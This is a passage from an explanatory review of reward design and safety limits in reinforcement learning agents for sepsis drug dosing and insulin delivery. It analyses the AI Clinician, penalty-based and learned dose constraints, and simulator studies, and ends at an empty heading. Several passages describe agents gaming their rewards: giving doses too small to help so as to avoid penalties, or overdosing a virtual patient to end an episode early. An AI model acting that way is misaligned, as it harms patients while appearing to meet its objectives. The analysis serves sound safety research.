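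The finding that mortality was lowest when doses matched is also weak. Gottesman and colleagues obtained similar curves from a random policy. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues added that the published graph used each patient's average dose gap, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the reward. They trained their own version of the agent on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, using one-hour intervals. One patient's mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) stayed below the usual target of 65 mm Hg for much of a 15-hour period, and their agent recommended no treatment. They argued that without a short-term reward for adequate blood pressure, an agent cannot learn how blood pressure relates to the need for these drugs. They feared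 such an agent might also give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

Komorowski and colleagues answered that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one patient's record proved little. They also defended the choice of reward. Trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets in sepsis, and treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can worsen long-term survival. They had therefore rewarded survival, which they said "is what matters to patients". *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper that uses the AI Clinician as its example, agrees that a single pressure target now looks inappropriate.

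This is a sound argument against rewarding the agent for every improvement in blood pressure, and CAST supports it. It is less persuasive for very low pressures, where no one seriously disputes that doing nothing is dangerous.

The four-hour intervals caused a separate problem. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover with treatment within one interval. The record may then show a normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and the agent could learn to associate the two. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) revisited the choice of interval, but a language-model agent in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) still sets fluid and vasopressor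 levels every four hours.

On safety, Komorowski and colleagues replied that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, the agent therefore recommended a treatment that at most 5 percent of patients had received. They stressed that the agent was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

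### Four hazards and a 30-point penalty

Several of the same researchers then worked with safety engineers at the University of York to examine the agent's dangerous recommendations. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a procedure in which developers identify hazards, turn them into safety requirements, and collect evidence on whether the system meets them. According to *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post by Festor and Komorowski, one hazard they identified was that no fixed rule stopped the agent from making obviously dangerous decisions.

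The team used expert opinion and published research to define four such decisions, covering too little and too much of each drug. Two of them use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. All pressures in the table are in mm Hg.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Flagged decision | Occurrences of the condition | Flagged decisions by clinicians |
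|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL/hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Excess vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Missing fluid | Mean arterial pressure 55 or below and central venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
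| Excess fluid | Mean arterial pressure 75 or above, central venous pressure 15 or above, and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid (over 240 mL/hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Most of the 984,269 decision points in the data met none of these conditions, so the clinicians' decisions at those points could not be flagged. Untreated low pressure accounts for about 70 percent of the clinicians' flagged decisions.

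The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward for every flagged decision in the training records and retrained the agent. With the survival reward of the 2018 version, and leaving the discount aside, the total for one patient becomes

(+100 for survival or −100 for death) − 30 × (number of flagged decisions)

Survival and death are 200 points apart, so the 30-point penalty for one flagged decision is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point fall in the chance of survival. If the agent estimates that a flagged dose raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points compared with the best alternative, it gains 40 points, loses 30, and recommends the dose. If the estimated increase is 10 percentage points, it chooses something else. Penalties accumulate over a stay, and seven flagged decisions subtract 210 points, more than the difference between survival and death.

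Festor and colleagues arrived at a penalty of 30 points by trial and error, as one that was "necessary and sufficient" to change the policy. They did not base it on a judgement about how much a flagged decision should count against survival. They also used the same penalty for all four hazards, although an hour of untreated shock and an hour of unneeded fluid may do very different amounts of harm.

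All 25 treatments remained available to the agent, although the paper calls these penalties safety constraints and the blog post says the method limits the agent's action space, the set of treatments it can choose. The penalties are added to the survival reward with a weight of 30, so the agent can accept a penalty in exchange for higher expected survival. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, writing that designers can tune the penalty to reach a satisfactory trade-off between performance and safety.

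### How far the penalty changed the recommendations

Clinicians made 21,489 flagged decisions, or 2.2 percent of the total. (The four counts in the table add up to 1,000 more than this, possibly because some decisions met two definitions.) At the same decision points, the original agent would have made 20,079 and the retrained agent 18,929.

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained agent made 12 percent fewer flagged decisions than clinicians, a difference of 2,560. But the original agent, which had no penalties, already made 1,410 fewer than clinicians. Retraining with penalties avoided another 1,150, about 6 percent of the original agent's total. A rule blocking the flagged doses would have reduced the number to zero by definition, although the doses it substituted would not necessarily have been good ones.

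The original agent and clinicians differed statistically significantly on every hazard except missing fluid, the rarest, and the team checked the comparison across a range of blood-pressure thresholds. However, their test treats every decision as independent. A doctor who tolerates low pressure in one patient may do so for many hours, so the data contain less information than the same number of independent decisions would.

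Three features of the design may explain why so many flagged decisions remained. The first is the size of the penalty. At 30 points, the agent can still prefer a flagged treatment if it seems to improve survival by more than 15 percentage points. An agent that learns from records can easily overestimate a treatment's benefit by that much, particularly in states with few patients.

The records also make leaving low blood pressure untreated look safer than it is. Festor and colleagues found that patients who received no treatment for low pressure had lower SOFA scores and lower lactate, both signs of milder illness. Doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Such patients are more likely to survive regardless of treatment, so an agent that cannot fully distinguish them from sicker patients will partly attribute their survival to the lack of treatment.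 The penalty has to outweigh this error before it can change the recommendation.

Grouping patients into states could weaken the penalty further. In the 2018 design, every patient in a state receives the same recommendation. If the retrained agent used similar groups, and a fifth of the patients in one group had a pressure below 55, the average penalty for giving that group no treatment would be 6 points instead of 30. The agent might then still recommend no treatment, and each patient with a pressure below 55 would add to the number of flagged decisions.

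The retrained agent recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than the original. Festor and colleagues suggest that it may have been correcting untreated low pressure, and for some patients a low dose is probably the right treatment. But a patient given even the smallest dose no longer counts as untreated, so the agent could also reduce its penalties with doses too small to help, which would be a form of reward hacking. Counting flagged decisions is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers did not assess what happened to patients after flagged and unflagged decisions.

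### Why 99.5 and 90 are not comparable

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy from the records. The original agent scored 99.5, the retrained agent 90 and the clinicians 0. They concluded that the penalties improved safety without substantially reducing performance.

The original agent's score of 99.5 reflects survival alone, whereas the retrained agent's 90 reflects survival minus the penalties for its remaining flagged decisions. Festor and colleagues point out that a harsher reward would be expected to lower the estimate. The 9.5-point drop therefore does not measure how much the penalties reduced survival.

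The retrained agent's score of 90 could result from different death rates. Again leaving the discount aside, if the survival part of the score were still 99.5, the whole drop would come from penalties, at a rate of about one flagged decision for every three patients (9.5 / 30 = 0.32). If there were instead one flagged decision for every ten patients, penalties would account for only 3 points and the survival part would have fallen to 93. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so that fall would mean about 3 more deaths per 100 patients. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have to score both agents with the original survival reward and report the flagged decisions separately.

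Even then, the scores would be hard to trust. With rewards of +100 and −100, a value of 0 for the clinicians means that half their patients died. In the 2018 Boston data, 18.9 percent died within 90 days, and the 2018 study gave clinicians in its test hospitals a value of 56.9. A value of 99.5 means that almost everybody survives. The estimates are therefore little evidence of whether the penalties raised or lowered survival.

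Later studies have used other measures. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used quality scores that experts had assigned to each treatment option to grade the choices of critical care physicians who received advice from an AI system. These scores are independent of the agent's reward but depend on the experts' judgement.

### When a flagged decision may be right

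Festor and colleagues describe the four hazards as obviously dangerous, but they list several reasons to doubt individual cases. There is no agreed cut-off for blood pressure that is too low or too high. Their cut-off for low pressure is 55, well below the usual target of 65, and an untreated patient incurs the full penalty at 54 but none at 56. They call central venous pressure a poor proxy for the amount of fluid in a patient's circulation, and used it because the records contained no closer measure. It also lacks a clear cut-off, so the two hazards that depend on it, missing and excess fluid, are less certain than the thresholds suggest.

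Some patients need treatment that the definitions classify as dangerous. After bleeding around the brain, the arteries that supply it can go into spasm, and doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure to keep blood flowing. Patients with a traumatic brain injury may also have a high pressure target. If such a patient receives the maximum dose of vasopressor at a pressure of 100, that may be the intended treatment. An agent that learns to lower the dose to avoid the penalty could harm the patient while its safety record improves.

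Patients near the end of life raise the opposite problem, because a doctor may leave their low blood pressure untreated if they have refused further treatment or if treatment would only prolong dying. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to exclude patients whose treatment was withdrawn, defined as those who received vasopressors, stopped them by the end of the recorded period, and died within 24 hours. This definition misses patients whose doctors decided never to start vasopressors. Festor and colleagues accept that some end-of-life patients remained in the data, which inflated the number of unsafe decisions attributed to clinicians and distorted what the agent learned.

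Other flagged decisions were probably mistakes. High doses of vasopressor at high blood pressure were more common in sicker patients, and Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have started a high dose when it was needed and neglected to reduce it. They also found that doctors were more likely to give large amounts of fluid to patients already overloaded with fluid if those patients were producing little urine. This is common practice, but it can be harmful and may not help the kidneys.

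The researchers could have estimated how many flagged decisions were justified. The Boston database includes diagnostic codes and clinicians' notes, so doctors could read the notes for a random sample of flagged decisions and look for a brain injury, a treatment limit or another explanation. This would show whether the 12 percent reduction compared with clinicians reflects fewer errors or an agent that lacked information the doctors had, and which facts to add to the state before increasing the penalty. If the penalty were increased without adding that information, the agent would avoid more mistakes but also more correct decisions.

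## Sepsis: enforcing limits on drug doses

The 30-point penalty left most of the AI Clinician's flagged decisions in place, whereas a hard limit would have blocked them all. Limits on harm to the patient are harder to enforce when the agent learns only from records. Designers must give each recorded decision a harm score and train the policy to keep its estimated total score below a set limit, while staying close to treatments that doctors have used.

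### Sudden changes of dose

The four hazards in the AI Clinician study concern the dose at a single moment. An earlier paper by Jia, Burden and colleagues, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2020), addressed sudden changes in dose. Clinicians normally adjust vasopressors in steps, since an abrupt change can make blood pressure rise or fall sharply. Jia and colleagues pointed out that reinforcement learning agents considered only the patient's current state when recommending a dose. Such an agent might recommend no vasopressor at noon and the maximum at four o'clock because one laboratory result had moved the patient into a different group.

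Designers can reduce abrupt dose changes by penalising each change or by setting a hard limit, such as forbidding any dose more than 0.2 µg/kg/min above or below the previous one. Both methods require the state to include the previous dose. The hard limit can be dangerous in an emergency. With four-hour intervals and a maximum step of 0.2, an agent that starts at 0.2 needs 12 hours to reach 0.8, which is far too slow for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

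*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) measured how often an unrestricted agent makes such jumps. The agent follows a published design and can recommend any dose instead of one of five levels. It changed the vasopressor dose by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive intervals in 21 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent for doctors. It recommended doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min in 7.4 percent of cases, compared with 2.3 percent for doctors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.2 µg/kg/min as the typical range and describes anything over 0.5 as high.

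### Inferring a limit from clinicians' records

Fang and colleagues wanted a dose limit that varied with the patient, since people differ in how much of the drug they tolerate. A fixed cap would have removed the high doses but ignored these differences. They tried to infer the limit from the treatment of 14,313 sepsis patients, using inverse constrained reinforcement learning. This method assumes that doctors pursued the same reward as the agent while respecting unwritten limits. If doctors avoided a treatment that would have earned more reward, the algorithm classes that treatment as probably breaking one of those limits.

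The method needs examples of unsafe treatment, which it generates as follows:

1. One model learns to imitate doctors' doses, given the patient's history and a target for total future reward. A second, called a world model, learns to predict the patient's next state and reward.
2. The researchers set a target higher than doctors achieved. Starting from the condition of real patients, the two models then produce imaginary treatment sequences of ten intervals each, which the researchers label as violations.
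3. A neural network called the constraint transformer learns to give a high cost to the imaginary sequences and a low cost to the real ones.
4. A separate agent trains on the original reward, with a ceiling on its expected total cost.

The constraint transformer calculates the cost of a sequence as

C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

where cₜ is the cost at interval t, given everything that has happened so far, and wₜ is the importance the network assigns to that interval. Because it uses the history, it can in principle recognise a sudden change of dose that would look normal in isolation.

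The second step is the weak point because no doctor judged the imaginary sequences. A treatment that was better than the doctors' would also earn more reward than theirs, so the method could label it unsafe. The researchers also tested targets from 1 to 50 points. Their reward depends on the SOFA score, and under the published reward formula a patient can earn no more than about 7 points over ten intervals, even by going from the worst possible score to a perfect one. No patient could therefore reach a target of 10 or more. The choice of target had little effect on the final policy's performance.

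Fang and colleagues found that patients with higher costs died more often, and that the cost rose with SOFA and lactate and when blood pressure or heart rate left the normal range. They took this as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions. But a cost that measured only severity would give the same result, because very ill patients die more often however well doctors treat them. To limit doses, the cost has to be higher for a bad dose than for a good one in the same patient, and this comparison does not test whether it is.

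### Hand-written limits and a limit from GPT-4

For comparison, Fang and colleagues wrote a simple cost function by hand. It adds one point for giving more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours and one point for a vasopressor dose above 1 µg/kg/min. An agent trained with this cost function never gave more than 0.0011 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, which is effectively none.

The researchers blame the crudeness of the rule, which assigns the same cost to 3,000 mL of fluid as to slightly over 2,000 and ignores differences between patients. Neither fault explains why a vasopressor ceiling of 1 would stop an agent from giving 0.1, which incurs no cost. The training algorithm is a more likely cause. It imitates recorded sequences that match a requested level of reward and cost, so a request for low cost may lead it to imitate the treatment of patients whose doses never came near the ceiling, many of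 whom needed no vasopressor. The reward may also have contributed, because SOFA's cardiovascular component counts vasopressor treatment as a sign of organ failure, so giving the drug can itself worsen the score.

The researchers also gave medical background to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to write a cost function. The resulting function kept the two ceilings and added a point when the vasopressor dose changed by more than a threshold. As published, the formula counts only increases, so an agent could stop the drug abruptly without a penalty.

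### What the fall to zero means

With the learned cost, the agent's highest recommended dose was 0.11 and its largest dose change was 0.10, so neither exceeded 0.75. Fang and colleagues call these doses appropriate and contrast them with those under the hand-written cost, where the agent recommended almost no treatment.

The agent's highest dose for any patient was 0.11, which is at the bottom of the range the researchers describe as typical. Doctors exceeded 0.75 in 2.3 percent of decisions, presumably for patients in severe shock, and the agent would have given those patients less than a sixth as much. The result for sudden changes is no further evidence of safety, because doses between 0 and 0.11 cannot change by 0.75. The researchers did not report this test for GPT-4's cost function, so its rule against sudden changes remains unproven.

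Another of their results is hard to reconcile with such low doses. They report a root-mean-square difference of 1.13 between the agent's vasopressor doses and the doctors', compared with 0.32 for a policy of never giving the drug. An agent that never gives more than 0.11 can differ from the doctors by at most 0.43 (0.32 + 0.11). The agent's caution therefore cannot explain the larger difference, though Fang and colleagues say it does. The two tests may have used different dose scales or different versions of the policy.

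### A survival measure that favours low doses

To compare policies, Fang and colleagues devised a measure they call ω, the "probability of approaching the optimal policy". They select equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, and calculate how far each patient's actual dose was from the dose the agent would have given. They then take the half of the sample with the smallest differences:

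ω = survivors in that half / all patients in that half

An agent whose recommendations were unrelated to survival would score about 50 percent. The table gives ω for fluid and vasopressor doses combined, for agents trained with four existing algorithms.

| Training algorithm | No cost | Hand-written cost | GPT-4 cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.0% | 49.4% | 50.7% | 56.2% |
| COptiDICE | 51.3% | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
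| BCQ-Lagrangian | 49.4% | 53.7% | 57.9% | 54.5% |
| Constrained decision transformer | 58.9% | 57.8% | 56.4% | 60.0% |

The learned cost scored highest with three of the four algorithms, and GPT-4's cost scored highest with the fourth. GPT-4's cost also beat the hand-written one with three of the four. Fang and colleagues emphasise an improvement of 8.85 percentage points over the unrestricted agent that made the sudden changes, which scored 51.15 percent. The constrained decision transformer accounted for 7.75 of those points without any cost function. Adding the learned cost contributed the other 1.1 points, which is within the variation between runs.

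ω is not a mortality rate. Nobody received the agent's treatment, and half of the sample had died by design. It also has the weakness that Gottesman and colleagues identified in similar comparisons: an agent that gives little vasopressor will agree most closely with the doctors of patients who needed little, and more of those patients survive. Fang and colleagues' own results contain a test of this. The agent with the hand-written cost gave practically no vasopressor, yet it scored 59.9 percent when they measured ω on vasopressor doses alone. The unrestricted agent scored 51.5 percent and the agent with the learned cost 65.2 percent. Much of the learned cost's advantage on this measure could therefore come from giving less of the drug.

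The more conventional estimates conflict. Importance sampling ranked the agent with the learned cost first among ten policies. A doubly robust estimator, which combines importance sampling with a predictive model, ranked it last, below a policy that chose doses at random.

### Guarded offline learning

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines two restrictions. A guardian keeps the agent within combinations of patient state and treatment that the records support, because predictions about untried treatments are unreliable. A separate safety cost, based on medical knowledge, addresses bad treatments that doctors used often enough for the predictions to look reliable.

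Yan and colleagues report 78 percent lower estimated mortality and 51 percent more reward than clinicians achieved. If 18.9 percent of the clinicians' patients died, as in the 2018 Boston data, a 78 percent reduction would leave mortality at about 4 percent. The safety cost may well rule out dangerous doses, but an estimate this favourable deserves as much suspicion as the AI Clinician's original score.

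### Checking limits with formal verification

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, instead calculated outcomes exactly within a model of sepsis. COOL-MC is a tool that analyses trained agents using probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability of an event in a Markov decision process. Gross used it on ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that condenses the records of about 17,000 patients into 717 states. The benchmark uses the same data processing and 25 treatments as the AI Clinician.

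In this model, the best possible policy saves 87.5 percent of patients and the worst saves 63.3 percent. Mortality therefore cannot fall below 12.5 percent, about three times the 4 percent implied by the guarded agent's estimate. The gap shows how much the apparent benefit of treatment depends on the model, but it does not refute the estimate, because the two models differ.

The same calculations can show whether a limit is achievable before anyone trains an agent. Under any policy, at least 52.7 percent of the model's patients pass through a state with mean blood pressure in the lowest quarter, so no policy could meet a limit of 50 percent. The probability of reaching a state with both high SOFA and high lactate ranges from 20.5 to 41.5 percent depending on the policy, so a limit of 30 percent would be achievable and would exclude some policies.

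Gross then trained an agent to imitate the best policy and had it practise with a shield that replaced any treatment not among the best available for survival. The shield therefore enforced the reward and did not directly limit doses. The agent reached the maximum of 87.5 percent, as expected from this training. In about a tenth of simulated stays, it gave the highest doses of fluid and vasopressor together.

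The more useful finding is that the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours had the most influence on the agent's choice in 93.4 percent of states. Gross suspects that the agent had learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that it might fail with patients outside the model. The agent may also have used the previous dose to tell the model's 716 patient groups apart, and neither habit would have been visible in its survival score.

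These results are exact only for the model. Its transition probabilities come from care given between 2001 and 2012, and the benchmark's designers warn against using it to guide medical practice. COOL-MC can check only policies that depend on the current state alone. Verifying a limit on sudden vasopressor changes would therefore require adding the last dose to the state, which could multiply the number of states by five, since there are five dose levels.

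### Lactate limits in simulated patients

A limit can apply to the patient's condition as well as to the dose. Wang and colleagues set a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L in the continuous-time method described earlier, where the agent also decides when to check the patient. They built a simulator from the records of one representative patient and allowed the agent at most eight treatment decisions. They tested each version of the agent in 500 runs and counted a run as safe if lactate stayed within the limit after the first 20 hours.

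| Agent | Safe runs | Mean lactate (mmol/L) | Mean SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate limit, agent chooses timing | 100% | 6.23 | 7.85 |
| Lactate limit, evenly spaced checks | 0.6% | 8.53 | 8.15 |
| No limit, agent chooses timing | 25.8% | 6.60 | 8.92 |

The difference in safety is large, but the limit is very permissive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that intensive care doctors consider lactate above 2 abnormal and associate levels above 4 with much higher mortality, but lactate averaged 6.23 in the runs that all counted as safe. They also caution that the differences in SOFA are modest and may not matter to patients.

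Many of the same researchers used a stricter limit in *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing treatment agents. They built 770 simulators, each from one sepsis patient's records, and tested policies on 70 patients whose data they had kept out of the shared training models. The agents control oxygen, fluids and vasopressors. Their reward is based on SOFA, and a separate safety cost adds one point each for lactate of at least 4.0 mmol/L, oxygen saturation of 88 percent or less, and a vasopressor dose at or above a set maximum. The benchmark reports the percentage of time that lactate stays below 4.0 mmol/L.

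One agent, trained with a Lagrange multiplier on the whole population and treating at fixed intervals, kept lactate below the limit 89 percent of the time on average. The standard deviation between patients was 29 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, so nearly every patient must have stayed on one side of the limit almost all the time. For the average to be 89 percent, about eight of the 70 patients must have spent nearly their whole stay above it. Some may have arrived with high lactate that no treatment could have lowered quickly.

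Agents trained on the individual patient had a better mean SOFA score when they chose the timing than when it was fixed (6.20 versus 6.41), but lactate stayed below its limit for less of the time (96.0 versus 97.5 percent). These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and the researchers trained each policy only once. They also stress that a simulator built from records can be checked against the treatment patients received but cannot show what another treatment would have done.

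### Lactate as a proxy

Lactate can rise even when blood flow to the tissues is adequate. Adrenaline, which doctors sometimes use as a vasopressor, increases lactate production, and a failing liver clears lactate slowly. An agent with a lactate limit could therefore withhold adrenaline from a patient who needs it, or keep giving fluid to a patient whose lactate is high because of liver failure.

In the MedGym simulator, the proxy also depends on assumptions about vasopressors. In the equations that guide the simulator's predictions, these drugs raise lactate by reducing blood flow to the tissues, although a component learned from the data can modify this effect. The reward counts vasopressor use as organ failure in the SOFA score and subtracts a further penalty for it, and the safety cost penalises high doses. Vasopressors therefore count against the agent in four ways. The simulated patient's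 state does not include blood pressure, although low blood pressure is the main reason for giving vasopressors. An agent that gave too little of the drug might therefore score well on both reward and safety.

The researchers also tested MedGym on patients with low blood pressure, using a target range of 65 to 80 mm Hg. The safety measure counts only time spent below 65 as unsafe. Patients under one policy averaged 81, just above the range, and any time they spent far above 80 counted as safe.

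### Whether limits only move the problem

These cases support the objection that limits replace the problem of choosing weights with that of choosing thresholds. Lactate limits of 8.5 and 4.0 lead to very different judgements of the same policy, just as two different weights might.

As with toxicity limits, the reply is that people can check a threshold stated in clinical units. Wang and colleagues could compare the 8.5 mmol/L lactate threshold with the levels that worry intensive care doctors and conclude that it needed more scrutiny. Fang and colleagues' reward multiplies its two SOFA terms by −0.25 and −0.2, and there is no clinical standard for those weights. Researchers can also retrain an agent at several thresholds and report how each one trades off against other outcomes, as Wang and colleagues recommend for lactate. This answers the objection as it applies to the choice of number,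 but adjusting the threshold won't help if lactate is the wrong thing to limit for a particular patient.

Learning the limit from clinicians avoids choosing a number by hand, but it may copy their habits. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes doctors' treatment was optimal in both reward and safety. A method that treats all recorded care as safe would also learn to accept doctors' mistakes, probably including some of the untreated low blood pressure that Festor and colleagues counted.

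One argument for learned limits is that doctors' habits contain knowledge that hand-written rules miss. A limit learned from records could allow high vasopressor doses for patients with brain injuries who need them, provided the patient's history contained enough information to identify that need. Yan and colleagues' combination is a sensible compromise because it uses records to identify which treatments doctors have tried and medical knowledge to exclude some of them. Its success depends on somebody choosing the right measures and thresholds for the written safety cost.

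Fang and colleagues' agent never gave more than 0.11 µg/kg/min, so it did not copy doctors' use of high doses. Some of the patients who received over 0.75 µg/kg/min might have done better with less. The records are unlikely to show whether they would have, because doctors rarely give low doses to patients in such severe shock.

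## Insulin dosing: proxy rewards in a diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they take it by injection or through a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high (hyperglycaemia), which causes chronic complications. Too much makes glucose fall too low (hypoglycaemia), which can quickly lead to coma or death. An agent that controls the pump has to balance the long-term harm of hyperglycaemia against the immediate danger of hypoglycaemia.

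Diabetes researchers can train insulin-dosing agents in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. They can therefore train an agent on one objective and measure exactly how the virtual patient fared on another, which is rarely possible in sepsis.

### The simulator and the glucose risk function

The UVA/Padova simulator models how glucose enters the blood from the gut and liver and how injected insulin lowers it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used an open-source version with 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Every five minutes, the agent receives a reading from a simulated glucose sensor and chooses an insulin dose. Its state contains the last four hours of readings and doses. Meals come at partly random times, and in the main version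 the agent gets no notice of them, so it has to infer them from rising glucose.

The reward at each step is minus the Magni risk, a published function of the glucose level b in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL):

risk(b) = 10 × (3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

Fox and colleagues state a risk of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL. The constants used here reproduce these values, but the formula printed in their paper does not.

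| Glucose (mg/dL) | 40 | 50 | 70 | 139 | 180 | 280 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 84 | 56 | 25 | 0 | 3.5 | 25 | 56 |

The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. The function has only one input, but like the weights in a weighted reward, it sets how much the harm of low glucose counts relative to the harm of high glucose. It penalises the agent equally for five minutes at 50 mg/dL and five minutes at 400 mg/dL.

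### Why ending the episode early could score best

Fox and colleagues foresaw a flaw in this reward. Risk is never below zero, so the reward is never positive, and the simulation stops when glucose reaches an extreme level. The agent can therefore limit its total penalty by ending the episode early, for example with a massive overdose.

If good control has an average risk of 6.5, about what Fox and colleagues' agent achieved, the total reward over a ten-day episode of 2,880 steps is −18,720. If an overdose instead takes glucose steadily from 140 to 10 mg/dL in three hours, risk averages about 60 and the total over those 36 steps is about −2,160. To stop the overdose from scoring higher than good control, they subtracted 100,000 points whenever glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL.

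| | No termination penalty | Penalty of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days of good control | −18,720 | −18,720 |
| Fatal overdose in three hours | −2,160 | −102,160 |

These totals are undiscounted. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Fox and colleagues used, good control has a return of about −650 and the overdose about −1,600, so an agent that already controls glucose well gains nothing by ending the episode. An agent early in training might have an average risk of 30, which gives a return of −3,000, so the overdose would be an improvement. The penalty, which shrinks to about 70,000 after three hours of discounting, makes the overdose far worse. It is then worse even than holding a patient just above 10 mg/dL forever, which has a return of about −40,000.

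This may explain why Fox and colleagues found the penalty crucial for agents trained from scratch but unnecessary for agents adapted from one patient to another. For the adapted agents, they replaced the penalty with 100 extra points per step. The agent then earns a positive reward at each step as long as glucose stays between about 36 and 573 mg/dL, so ending the episode forfeits future reward. The added constant matters because the agent can change the length of the episode; if all episodes were equally long, every policy would gain the same total.

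In a test on six virtual patients, the termination penalty cut the rate of catastrophic failure from 4.2 percent to 0.2 percent. A catastrophic failure was a ten-day run in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL. Unlike real people, these patients never eat to correct low glucose. The result does not prove that the agents had been exploiting the flaw, since the penalty also discourages ordinary dosing errors.

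The penalty was not enough to make training reliable. When Fox and colleagues used the agent from the last round of training, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. Picking the version with the lowest risk on validation data reduced the rate to nearly a fifth. The rate fell to 0.07 percent when, before picking, they discarded every version that had let glucose drop below 30 mg/dL during validation, which is in effect a hard limit on which agents to keep. Smaller tests could also miss rare failures. One set of agents failed 20 times in 9,000 runs, but not once in a smaller test that covered more than 12 years of simulated time.

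In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023) at Diabeloop, a company that develops automated insulin delivery, warn that agents trained in simulators learn the simulator's errors. They add that the UVA/Padova model may not represent hypoglycaemia accurately. They also describe an agent trained in another simulator, where glucose never levels off at a high value after a meal. That agent gave little background insulin even while glucose stayed above 225 mg/dL. In a real patient, the same policy could leave glucose high for hours. They train on records from real pump users instead, and stop all insulin when a forecast shows glucose heading too low.

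### Time in range, and charging for insulin

The simplest alternative to the risk function is a binary reward, which gives one point for each reading between 70 and 180 mg/dL and zero otherwise. Maximising it maximises time in range, the main clinical measure for automated insulin delivery. But readings of 65, 40 and 250 all score zero, so an agent would choose ten minutes at 40 over fifteen minutes at 190.

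Fox and colleagues compared an agent with a conventional controller, giving both information about meals. Their results, reported as medians, show how much the time-in-range measure can leave out.

| | Conventional controller | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 18.7% | 22.4% |
| Magni risk | 8.31 | 4.24 |

Time in range differs little between the two, although the agent nearly eliminated low glucose in exchange for more time above range. Fox and colleagues also tried time in range and distance from a target level as rewards, and found that the risk function led to less hypoglycaemia. The clinical targets that Beolet and colleagues list set a minimum of more than 70 percent of time in range and separately cap time below 70 mg/dL at 4 percent and time below 54 mg/dL at 1 percent. A designer could copy this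 by rewarding time in range and turning the caps into expected-cost limits.

None of these rewards charges for insulin. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their agent might use too much of it for that reason. Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, include a charge in what they call a zone reward:

- 10 points for each reading from 100 to 150 mg/dL;
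- minus 1 point when glucose is above 150 and rising, or below 100 and not rising;
- minus 100 points, and the end of the episode, below 70 or above 200;
- minus 0.1 × (dose)² at every step.

The penalty on insulin is meant to avoid insulin resistance, in which a person stops responding to small doses, but it matches this aim only loosely. The penalty is 2.5 points for a single five-unit dose and 0.5 points in total for five separate one-unit doses, so it discourages large single doses, which people need at meals, far more than heavy use overall.

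The zone reward largely avoids the early-termination flaw, because time in the target range earns points that an early end would forfeit. One of Basu and colleagues' agents nevertheless kept ending episodes in hypoglycaemia. It received only the current glucose level, and insulin goes on working long after a dose. The agent gave more insulin while earlier doses were still acting, and glucose fell below 70. The researchers then added an estimate of active insulin to the state:

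active insulin now = λ × (active insulin one step ago) + last dose

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the effect fades. With the same reward, this agent never ended one of its ten evaluation episodes in hypoglycaemia. A third agent, which received the history of its doses, also scored well but often overdosed after meals. Basu and colleagues tested only one virtual patient, so the ranking of the agents may not hold for others. The experiment does show that changing the state can remove a failure that looks like a fault in the reward.

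### Wrong weights, wrong quantity, wrong scope

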